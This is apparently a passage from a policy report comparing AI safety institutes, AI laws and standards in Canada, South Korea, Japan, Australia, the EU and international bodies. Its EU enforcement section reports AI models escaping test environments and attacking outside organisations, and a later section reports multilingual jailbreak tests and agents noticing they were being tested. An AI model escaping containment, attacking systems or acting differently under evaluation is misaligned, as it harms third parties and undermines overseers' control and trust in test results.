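The institute kept its name and two-part structure under Carney, and the government promised it another C$50 million in the 2026 strategy. But the new government changed how it talks about the institute. In November 2024, the industry department's *Question Period Note* (2024) advised the minister to begin answers in Parliament with the need to keep the most powerful AI systems safe. The department's *Question Period Note* (2025) advised Solomon to start with the technology's promise and then turn to the risks.

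The research has shifted less. Ten grants announced in June 2025 covered subjects including misinformation, and one of two larger projects launched that November studies bias against speakers of minority dialects. Canada was still funding work on subjects that the American and British governments cut that year, so a new leader doesn't always narrow the list of risks.

It is harder to establish how much testing the institute does. By late 2025 it had begun 13 government-directed projects on topics such as deepfake detection and autonomous agents, including some to develop benchmarks. It also took part in joint tests with other institutes. It did not publish its first blog post of guidance, on what evaluators should disclose about their tests, until July 2026, 20 months after its launch, according to the department's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* page. The strategy lists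 "transparent evaluations of AI models" among the uses of the new money, which suggests that the institute had done few of its own.

Ministers have started to give Canada's AI safety institute more specific work. CTV News' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* reported in 2026 that Solomon had the institute examining OpenAI's procedures. Without AIDA or a similar law, the institute has to rely on companies' cooperation, as the UK institute does.

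The largest recent sum for AI safety also went outside the institute. In September 2026 Solomon pointed to C$150 million for the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI, according to Global News' *Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety, minister says* (2026). That is 1.5 times the institute's original budget and promised increase combined.

Still, the institute was active at the end of 2026. In October the Canadian and British governments recommitted their institutes to working together, in the department's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). By then Solomon was also giving safety higher priority. On 3 December he called for a global AI safety board to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

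### South Korea: an act passed during an impeachment

An earlier South Korean AI bill lapsed in May 2024, when the National Assembly's four-year term ended. The next Assembly merged 19 proposals into a single bill, usually called the AI Basic Act, and passed it on 26 December 2024, twelve days after impeaching President Yoon for declaring martial law. The acting government promulgated the act on 21 January 2025, to take effect a year later.

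The bill survived the crisis because both main South Korean parties voted for it and because an impeachment doesn't dissolve the Assembly, which voters elect separately from the president. In Canada, by contrast, the prime minister's departure came with the end of the parliamentary session. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, and Lee won the election that June. Lee's Democratic Party had held the Assembly majority when the act passed, so he inherited a law that his own side had helped to write.

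The South Korean AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024, six days before martial law was declared, inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory. The act followed soon after, and its Article 12 gave the institute a legal basis. The institute's listed tasks include analysing risks, researching evaluation methods, working on standards and cooperating with foreign institutes.

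Article 12 of the Korean law allows the science minister to operate an AI safety institute but does not require it, whereas the American statute behind the AI RMF imposes a duty. A Korean minister could therefore close the institute without asking the Assembly to repeal anything. Article 12 still makes the institute's work and budget easier to defend.

The duties for powerful models are firmer. Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computing. The government's enforcement decree puts this at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same figure as in Biden's order, and adds further conditions. A company whose system qualifies must:

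- identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life
- set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents
- report the results to the science minister.

The act sets no direct fine for a developer that trains a qualifying model and files no report. The minister can order the company to comply, and the company faces a fine only if it ignores the order. The maximum is 30 million won, or roughly US$20,000, which is trivial beside the cost of training such a model. The law therefore relies mainly on publicity and on companies' wish to stay on good terms with the government.

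Lee's government softened the act further without changing its main duties. A lawmaker in Lee's party had proposed postponing those duties by three years, which would have required an amending act. Instead, the science ministry announced a grace period of at least a year during which it would not normally impose fines. The act took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026, so companies face little risk of a fine before 2027.

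The South Korean act therefore kept its name and the text of its main duties through a change of governing party. Its enforcement could still be delayed further, because the grace period is a ministerial policy that the same ministry could extend.

### Japan: one party, three prime ministers

The Japan AI Safety Institute came first. Kishida's government opened it in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. Several ministries share in directing the institute. It published guides to AI safety evaluation and red-teaming in September 2024, in the last weeks of Kishida's term, and revised both in March 2025, under Ishiba.

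Work on Japan's AI law also carried over from one prime minister to the next. Kishida's government convened an expert group on AI legislation in August 2024. Ishiba's cabinet approved a bill on 28 February 2025, and parliament passed it on 28 May. Ishiba had lost his lower-house majority the previous autumn, so the bill needed opposition votes. Takaichi's cabinet adopted the first national plan under the act in December 2025.

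Japan's AI Promotion Act met little resistance, probably because it places few demands on companies. It sets up a headquarters of ministers chaired by the prime minister and requires the government to adopt a national plan and to write guidelines in line with international norms. Companies have a duty to cooperate with government policy, but the act contains no penalties. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and offer guidance or advice.

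The act does not create the institute, which still rests on an administrative decision and so lacks legal protection. The institute has nevertheless kept its name and work through two changes of prime minister, and in December 2025 Takaichi promised to double its staff. This is probably because the same party has stayed in power and because the institute's guides are voluntary, which gives companies little to object to.

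Japan is also a weak test of durability, because no government hostile to this work has taken office. The Liberal Democrats changed coalition partner when Takaichi came to power, but none of the three prime ministers had campaigned against a predecessor's AI policy, as Trump had in the United States.

### Australia: the guardrails that never became a bill

In September 2024 Husic published the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which set out ten "guardrails" for organisations that use AI, such as assigning responsibility, testing systems and keeping records. On the same day he published a proposal to make ten guardrails mandatory for high-risk uses and for general-purpose models. Nine were nearly the same in both lists. The tenth voluntary guardrail asked organisations to consult the people affected, while the tenth mandatory one would require them to show that they complied.

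The proposal left open whether the government would amend existing laws one by one, pass a framework law that other laws would refer to, or write a single AI act for the whole economy. Consultation closed that October, and no bill followed before the May 2025 election.

Labor won that election with a larger majority, but Husic lost his cabinet post in a factional reshuffle and Ayres took over the portfolio. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until officials had checked whether existing laws left gaps. The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 then set the guardrails aside and relied on existing laws and regulators. Husic continued to argue for a dedicated AI act from the back benches.

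In October 2025 the Australian government also replaced the ten guardrails of its voluntary standard with new guidance built around six practices. The name and much of the text changed, but the guidance remained voluntary and kept most of the substance, including accountability, testing and human control. A company that had organised its procedures around the ten guardrails would mostly have had to renumber them.

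A week before it published the plan, the government announced an Australian AI Safety Institute with A$29.9 million in funding, due to open in early 2026. The institute is meant to test and monitor advanced AI and advise regulators, but not to regulate. Australia joined the international network of institutes in 2024 but was late to create its own. The institute has not yet faced a change of government.

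### Why the offices outlasted the bills

In Canada, the institute outlasted the legislation, contrary to the usual ranking of legal instruments, because AIDA was still a bill. AIDA could lapse without a vote or even an announcement, whereas Carney's government would have had to decide to close the institute, reassign its staff and unwind an agreement with CIFAR. A new government that has other priorities will tend to let bills lapse and leave existing offices in place.

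Passing the bill reverses this default. Once the Korean act was law, companies and lawmakers who disliked it needed a majority to delay it, and they settled for a grace period. Lewis's finding that statutory agencies last longer covers only agencies whose founding acts passed. It leaves out bodies that failed bills like AIDA would have created, such as Canada's AI and Data Commissioner, so it can make legislation look safer than it is for a government with little time left.

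Another possible explanation is that cost to companies mattered more than legal form. The two proposals that failed, in Canada and Australia, would have imposed duties on business. The institutes impose none and cost little to run. A government under pressure to promote AI can drop the duties and keep the institute as evidence that it still takes safety seriously. Japan's act, which passed quickly and has no penalties, also fits this explanation.

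South Korea fits the pattern less well, because its act imposes duties that survived a change of party. But the fines are small and the ministry has put them on hold, so even there the costly part of the law has not yet taken full effect.

### New ministers and new parties

A change of governing party did not reliably predict what happened in these four countries. South Korea kept its act after the governing party changed, while Australia kept the same party in government but dropped its main proposal within seven months of a new minister's arrival. This fits what James and colleagues found about new ministers in Britain.

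Canada is a less clear example, because the prime minister and the minister responsible for AI changed within two months of each other. The change of minister could explain Solomon's early remarks on regulation, but Carney created the post and chose Solomon for it. Canadian interest in safety then revived in 2026 under the same two men, so events can change a government's position without a change of personnel.

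The Australian evidence is also limited, because the change of minister is only one possible reason the guardrails were dropped. Ayres took over from Husic just as the Productivity Commission was preparing its advice, and while the Trump administration was pressing other countries not to regulate American technology companies. The plan may already have been in trouble by then, since Husic had not brought a bill to Parliament in the eight months between publishing the proposal and leaving office.

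## The European Union: standards resting on a law that was itself reopened

Canada and Australia never passed the AI laws they proposed, but the European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Two years later, an amending law postponed most of the duties on high-risk AI by sixteen months, just before they were due to start. The duties on general-purpose models remained in place, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

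### Who writes what

The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, turn these requirements into technical standards. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including Britain. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, three years before the Act became law.

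| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirements | Articles 9 to 15 | Articles 53 and 55 |
| Who writes the detail | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | Independent experts, in a process run by the Commission's AI Office |
| Resulting document | Harmonised standards | Code of Practice |
| Benefit of following it | A presumption of conformity | A way to demonstrate compliance, but no presumption |
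| Who enforces the rules | Mostly national authorities | The Commission |

A presumption of conformity means that authorities assume a company meets a requirement if it follows the matching standard. The company may use another method, but it then has to prove that the method meets the requirement. In its formal request for the standards, the European Commission confirmed that the presumption covers Articles 9 to 15 and begins only once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal.

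The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it reviews each standard before citing it. The Ombudsman had also asked how open and inclusive the drafting was. Anyone can read the AI Act or the AI RMF for free, but the German edition of the draft standard on risk management costs at least €173.40.

The Commission cites a dated edition of each standard. If CEN and CENELEC later revise the standard, the new edition gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it. Trump's 2017 cybersecurity order, by contrast, applied to whichever edition was current. The European method makes updates slower, but nobody can change the legal effect of a standard just by rewriting it.

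### Risk management, from Article 9 to the draft standard

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must estimate those risks in normal use and foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand. Any remaining risk must be acceptable, but the article does not define "acceptable".

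CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard also known as prEN 18228, turns this into a procedure. It would apply to the bank in the earlier example, because the Act treats most credit scoring as high-risk. That bank's model wrongly refused reliable borrowers with short credit histories more often than others. Under the draft, the bank would:

1. Set objective criteria for acceptable risk. It might decide, for example, that the gap between the two groups must not exceed three percentage points.
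2. Trace how a hazard could cause harm. Thin data on recent immigrants could lead the model to score a reliable applicant too low, so that the applicant loses the loan and borrows elsewhere at a higher rate.
3. Estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and test the model according to a written plan.
4. Reduce the risk in a set order of preference, starting with the design of the model and its data. Safeguards such as human review come next, and warnings to users come last.
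5. Judge each remaining risk and then all of them together, and keep collecting information once the model is in use.

In the earlier example, a five-point gap remained after the bank's changes. That gap would fail a three-point limit but pass a six-point one, and the draft doesn't specify which limit to choose. NIST left the same question open in the AI RMF. But the European bank would have to record its limit and its reasons in a file that authorities could ask to see, which makes it harder to adjust the limit after a disappointing test.

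The draft is also narrower than the AI RMF. It covers harm to people but excludes risks to the organisation, so the bank could not offset unfair refusals against the money it saved by avoiding bad loans.

The draft does not yet give anyone a presumption of conformity. The committee finalised a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission with a revised scope, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation. The version for public comment is dated May 2026. Germany's comment period ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to the catalogue entry *AI Risk Management* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body.

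### How the standards fell behind

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, more than a year before the high-risk duties were due to begin. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline. They had to write new texts where international standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, did not match the Act. Product safety methods also suited some of the work poorly, because they were developed mainly for physical injuries. The risk management draft needs a separate annex on deciding when interference with a fundamental right is acceptable.

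In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed on a shortcut, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the public comment stage ends with a positive result, they can skip the final vote and publish the standard. They would then deal with the comments in the next edition. They called the measure "exceptional and temporary".

The first standard was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers a company's management system under Article 17, but none of the seven requirements in Articles 9 to 15. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything".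 A company could follow it closely and still have no cited standard for judging whether its model is safe enough.

EN 18286 took a little under a year to get from the start of public comment to the Official Journal. At that pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard in the summer or early autumn of 2027, a few months before the postponed duties begin.

### The elections of 2024 and a change of priorities

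The elections of June 2024 moved the European Parliament to the right. Ursula von der Leyen stayed on as Commission president but, as in Australia, the person responsible for AI changed. Thierry Breton, the commissioner most closely associated with the Act, resigned in September, and Henna Virkkunen took over digital policy in the new Commission. That Commission took office in December and put much more weight on economic competitiveness.

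The Commission first dropped a separate proposal on liability, which it had made in 2022 to help people harmed by AI win compensation. The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. It could do this alone because the proposal had never become law. Canada's AI bill, also never enacted, had lapsed in January 2025.

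The Commission could not change the AI Act without the agreement of Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but on 19 November it proposed a delay in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025).

### What the omnibus changed

The final law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Its preamble lists the "delayed preparation of standards" and slow preparations by national authorities among the reasons for the changes.

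| Subject | AI Act, 2024 | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as credit and hiring | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards and other support are ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the same decision, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
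| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Governments and the Commission encourage training; no company duty | Companies must support training but need not guarantee any level |
| Public register of systems in listed areas that providers judge not to be high-risk | Entry required, with reasons | No entry required | Entry required, without reasons or a list of countries |
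| AI in machinery | Covered directly | Covered directly | Moved to machinery law, with equivalent rules due by 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |
| Systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

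Parliament and the Council kept more of the Act than the Commission had proposed. They restored the register and part of the training duty, and replaced the Commission's flexible start dates with fixed ones. But they went further than the Commission in one respect, by removing machinery from the Act's direct scope.

Several smaller changes reduce the number of systems covered. AI used only for convenience or non-safety quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 which of the Act's requirements it can limit for products covered by other safety laws that already protect people equally well.

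A company that decides its hiring tool is not high-risk must still list the tool in the public register and keep a record of its reasoning, which authorities can request. But the public entry will no longer summarize that reasoning, so journalists and rejected applicants will find the company's decision harder to challenge.

The delay will also have effects after it ends, because systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which have until August 2030 to comply. A bank that introduces a loan model in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without following Article 9, whereas under the original dates it would have had to comply from the first day. Protection will often be weaker for systems introduced during the sixteen-month delay, although the European Parliament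 and Council described the aim as simplification without reducing protection.

The Commission added to the uncertainty it wanted to relieve. The Act gave it until February 2026 to issue guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, but they were still in draft when the omnibus appeared in July, according to *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

### The duties on general-purpose models

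The omnibus did not change the main duties on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required their providers to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk when its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

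The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, a developer commits to write a safety framework, as several companies had already done voluntarily, and to define in advance how much risk it will accept. The developer then assesses each model for risks including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation, and reports to the AI Office. These commitments are close to what NIST recommended in AI 800-1, its stalled misuse guide.

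OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta is still bound by the Act but must demonstrate compliance in some other way.

The omnibus slightly weakened the code's legal position. The Commission can no longer formally approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU, and must instead publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that formal approval was unnecessary because codes have "limited legal effect".

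### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained enforcement powers over these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than South Korea's act allows.

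The omnibus gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own models. With some exceptions, such as AI in regulated products, the office alone now supervises these systems. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and order access to the system. They can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company cooperates. The law provides for the office to have "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the normal budget process, so a later budget could weaken the office without changing these powers.

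Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic had disclosed that Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

So far the Commission has only requested information from both companies. Its October requests asked, among other things, whether the attacks had affected organisations in the EU, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies.

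*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both companies were testing when the breaches happened.

The argument for covering them is that Article 55 includes systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument is probably stronger if the company was already selling the model involved. If the exclusion applies, the Commission will have strong powers over released models but little control over the tests in which these models escaped.

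The Commission can fine a company that refuses to hand over documents or blocks an evaluation, whereas Britain's institute relies on companies' goodwill. The Commission has not yet shown that it will use these powers against a major American developer.

### What the statute gained and what it cost

Trump ended the American duty to report large training runs in a single day. The omnibus took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, and supporters of the Act could see each stage. The EU's data protection authorities published a joint opinion on the proposal in January 2026. Parliament adopted amendments on 26 March and replaced them on 16 June with a text agreed with the Council (European Parliament, 2026). Lawmakers hurried to finish before the old duties were due to begin on 2 August, a deadline mentioned in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, and the omnibus entered into force six days before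 that date.

None of the omnibus's 43 numbered amendments to the AI Act rewrites Article 9, 53 or 55. CEN and CENELEC could therefore continue with the same risk management standard, although some products may later be exempt from parts of it. In the United States, by contrast, the White House could order cuts to NIST's framework without a vote.

But the statute also gave opponents a single text to challenge. Once the Commission reopened it to change the dates, the provisions on the register, staff training and machinery were open to negotiation too. A dispute over one standard would have been much narrower.

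Tying the law to the standards also meant that delays in the standards gave companies a case against enforcing the law. NIST has been slow to revise the AI RMF, but no company's legal duties depend on the revision. In the EU, companies could argue that it was unfair to enforce requirements before anyone had finished explaining how to meet them. The argument had merit, especially for small firms that could not afford to develop their own methods. But it also gave companies that disliked the requirements a reason to welcome delay, and some of those companies help write the standards. This conflict of interest does not prove that anyone stalled the work.

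Political pressure probably contributed to the delay, along with the late standards. CEN and CENELEC had already missed their deadline when the Commission refused a pause in July 2025, so late standards alone do not explain the later decision. The general-purpose duties started on time, and their Code of Practice was ready a few weeks before they took effect. They also fall on a small number of mostly American companies, whereas the high-risk duties affect manufacturers, banks and employers across Europe. Either difference could explain why the high-risk duties were delayed and the general-purpose duties were not.

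The Act let the Commission write its own "common specifications" if standards were late, but those were late too. Lawmakers fixed the new dates, so the duties will start in December 2027 even if the standards are unfinished, unless the EU passes another amending law. The original date was also fixed, however, and companies now have a precedent for requesting another delay.

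## International networks and international standards

The European Union's AI standards rest on a law that binds 27 countries. Most other international arrangements on AI standards are looser, and a government can usually leave them without breaking any law. The second Trump administration declined to back some of these arrangements, stayed in others and changed its terms for taking part.

### The network of institutes

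Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced a plan for a global network of AI safety institutes in May 2024, as an AI summit opened in Seoul (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*). The network first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the presidential election. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which became its chair.

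The members' priorities were research, good practice in testing, common ways to interpret results, and sharing information with more countries. They also agreed that risk assessments should be transparent and reproducible, among other qualities. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. The American share, $3.8 million, was to come through the foreign aid agency USAID, which the Trump administration dismantled in 2025 despite the international announcement.

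### Three joint tests

| | Pilot, 2024 | Second test | Third test, fraud and data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models, working as agents |
| Languages | Up to 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Material | Three public benchmarks | 699 prompts on five kinds of harm | 156 tasks |
| Main result | Scores depended on the method | Safeguards slightly weaker outside English | Average pass rates of 46% and 23% |
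| US role | Joint leader | None | None |

In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same model on the same questions to see whether their scores would match. On a set of school maths problems, Singapore at first measured 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* traces the gap to two technical choices, which were how long an answer the model could write and how the software picked the final answer out of the text. Once the teams had fixed these, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

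A reading test produced a wider gap, although nobody had made a mistake. The test included questions with no answer, to see whether the model would invent one. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining the model's instructions. It got a score of 82.7 out of 100, compared with 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain. Readers who saw only the scores could mistake them for the results of three different models. An institute under political pressure could change how it runs a test to get a more convenient score, and an agreed method would make that harder to hide.

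For the second test, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that safeguards in every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. The safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. In Malay, Mandarin and several other languages, the models sometimes warned that a request was harmful and then partly answered it.

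Translation also caused problems. Some prompts left names in English, so the model received a mixture of two languages, and others referred to Japanese media figures. Most languages also had few human graders. The institutes tried using another AI model to grade the responses, but Vij and colleagues concluded that people still had to check its grades.

In the International Network's third joint test, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

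In one kind of task from the first part, a user asks an agent to post messages from a file, one of which contains a password. A safe agent leaves that message out or asks the user what to do. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other between 14% and 35%. Those rates are well below those in the second test, where the models only answered questions.

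The low rates partly reflect how the institutes scored the tasks. An agent failed a harmless task if it refused it, and sometimes if it could not use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Some failures came from translation, for instance when translators changed a name in the task but not in the tool. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so the smaller differences between languages could be due to chance.

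Seah and colleagues treat the exercise as a study of testing methods, and it was more useful as one. People and AI graders disagreed on 15 to 41% of the tasks, depending on the grader and the language. In one case, the AI graders classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. A few agents noticed that they were in a simulation, which makes their behaviour a poorer guide to how they would act in real use.

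The United States did not take part in the second or third test, though all nine other members took part in both. Neither report gives a reason. The change of government is an obvious explanation, since the American institute had helped to lead the pilot two months before Trump took office. The institute also lost its director in February 2025, so it may have had too few people for the work.

### "Safety" leaves the network's name

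In December 2025 the US centre hosted the network in San Diego, where the network took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. But the British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year. Britain also became the network's coordinator.

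The Trump administration kept the United States in the network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits the founding to CAISI, a name the US centre adopted seven months after the San Francisco meeting. NIST also gave a new reason for belonging, to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

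American influence on the network's documents has stayed strong. The consensus that members reached in San Diego drew on the US centre's work, including AI 800-2, the draft benchmark guide that informed the network's July 2026 guidance. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members met in Seoul that month and plan to write about testing agents next.

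By then the United States, Canada, Japan and South Korea had all changed leaders since the launch, but all ten members remained. South Korea had joined under President Yoon and served as host under President Lee. The network still runs tests and writes guidance, though it has a narrower name and the United States did not take part in the later tests.

### How ISO and IEC make standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are non-governmental bodies in Geneva. Their members are national standards bodies, one for each country. A joint committee has written their AI standards since 2017. The American member of ISO is the American National Standards Institute, a private non-profit.

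Experts write a draft, the committee comments on it, and the national bodies vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. For example, if only 30 participating members vote, with 22 in favour and 8 against, the draft has enough support (73%) but fails because 27% of the votes are against it.

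Each member country has one vote at ISO, so no president can pass, block or withdraw a standard alone. Trump could order NIST's staff to stop attending, but employees of American companies would still take part through the American National Standards Institute. But the process is slow. A standard often takes about three years to develop, and members need to review it only every five years.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 require

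ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and routines through which an organisation controls its use of AI. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets these requirements. ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, adapts ISO's general risk management guide to give advice on managing AI risks. Organisations can't be certified against it.

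The bank with the loan model would do much the same under 42001 as under the AI RMF. Its senior managers would adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Its staff would assess risks to the bank and, separately, the model's possible effects on applicants. They would choose safeguards, explain any omissions from the standard's list, and carry out internal audits. The managers would then have to review the results and correct what was not working.

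The auditor would check whether the bank had done all this and kept records. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on how much more often a model may wrongly refuse people with short credit histories than other applicants, so a certificate would not show that the remaining gap was acceptable.

A crosswalk is a table that matches the passages of one document to those of another. NIST's online resource centre hosts crosswalks from the AI RMF to both standards, based on their final drafts. In outline, the documents correspond like this:

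| AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 23894 |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Leadership, policy and responsibilities | Commitment by managers, and risk management built into normal work |
| Map | The organisation's situation, and impact assessment | Scope, context and identification of risks |
| Measure | Monitoring, internal audit and management review | Analysis and evaluation of risks |
| Manage | Treatment of risks, and correction of failures | Treatment of risks, then monitoring and review |

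A crosswalk helps a company avoid doing the same work twice. It also identifies provisions in another standard that the company can follow if NIST weakens its framework. If NIST deleted the category on workforce diversity, the crosswalk's row for that category would no longer match anything in the AI RMF, but the ISO text and the company's certificate would not change. NIST has also published crosswalks with Japan's AI guidelines for business and with AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework.

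Despite these tables, NIST can rewrite the AI RMF without asking ISO, and its statutory duty to align the framework with international standards applies only "as appropriate".

### Rules that favour international standards

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base compulsory technical rules for products on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or unsuitable. A rule that follows such a standard for a legitimate aim, such as safety, is presumed not to restrict trade unnecessarily. South Korea, for example, would be safer from a trade complaint if it based detailed requirements for AI in medical devices on an ISO standard.

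The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade gives governments less reason to follow international standards for AI than for manufactured products. It covers goods, whereas companies supply much AI as an online service. Its main obligation applies to compulsory rules, while NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and most evaluation guidance are voluntary. Enforcement is also slow, and the WTO's appeal body lost the ability to hear cases in December 2019, after the United States blocked new appointments.

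American law has a similar rule in the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that writes its own standard instead has to explain why to the White House budget office. The office's Circular A-119 sets out the details, including the requirement that a consensus body be open, balance the interests involved and allow appeals. A president can have the circular rewritten, but only Congress can change the act.

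These rules arguably favour ISO/IEC 42001 over the AI RMF, because NIST wrote the framework itself, even if it consulted widely. They would make it awkward for a new administration to invent its own management standard for federal purchases of AI, but would not prevent it from removing topics from a voluntary NIST guide.

### Declarations and who signed them

| Text | Supporters | US position |
|---|---|---|
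| OECD AI principles, May 2019 | 42 countries at adoption | Endorsed under Trump |
| Hiroshima principles and code, October 2023 | The G7 | Endorsed under Biden |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including China, and the EU | Signed under Biden |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU | Signed under Biden |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, including China and India | Declined under Trump |
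| AI opportunity statement, June 2026 | 35 countries | Led under Trump |

The AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, are the best test of whether one government's endorsement of an international standard restrains a later government. The first Trump administration endorsed the principles, and NIST adapted its definition of an AI system from them. They call for AI that promotes the inclusion of under-represented groups and protects the natural environment, and a 2024 revision added a call to address misinformation. The second Trump administration told NIST to cut passages on related topics from the AI RMF while the United States still adhered to the principles. The instruction broke no law because the principles are a non-binding recommendation.

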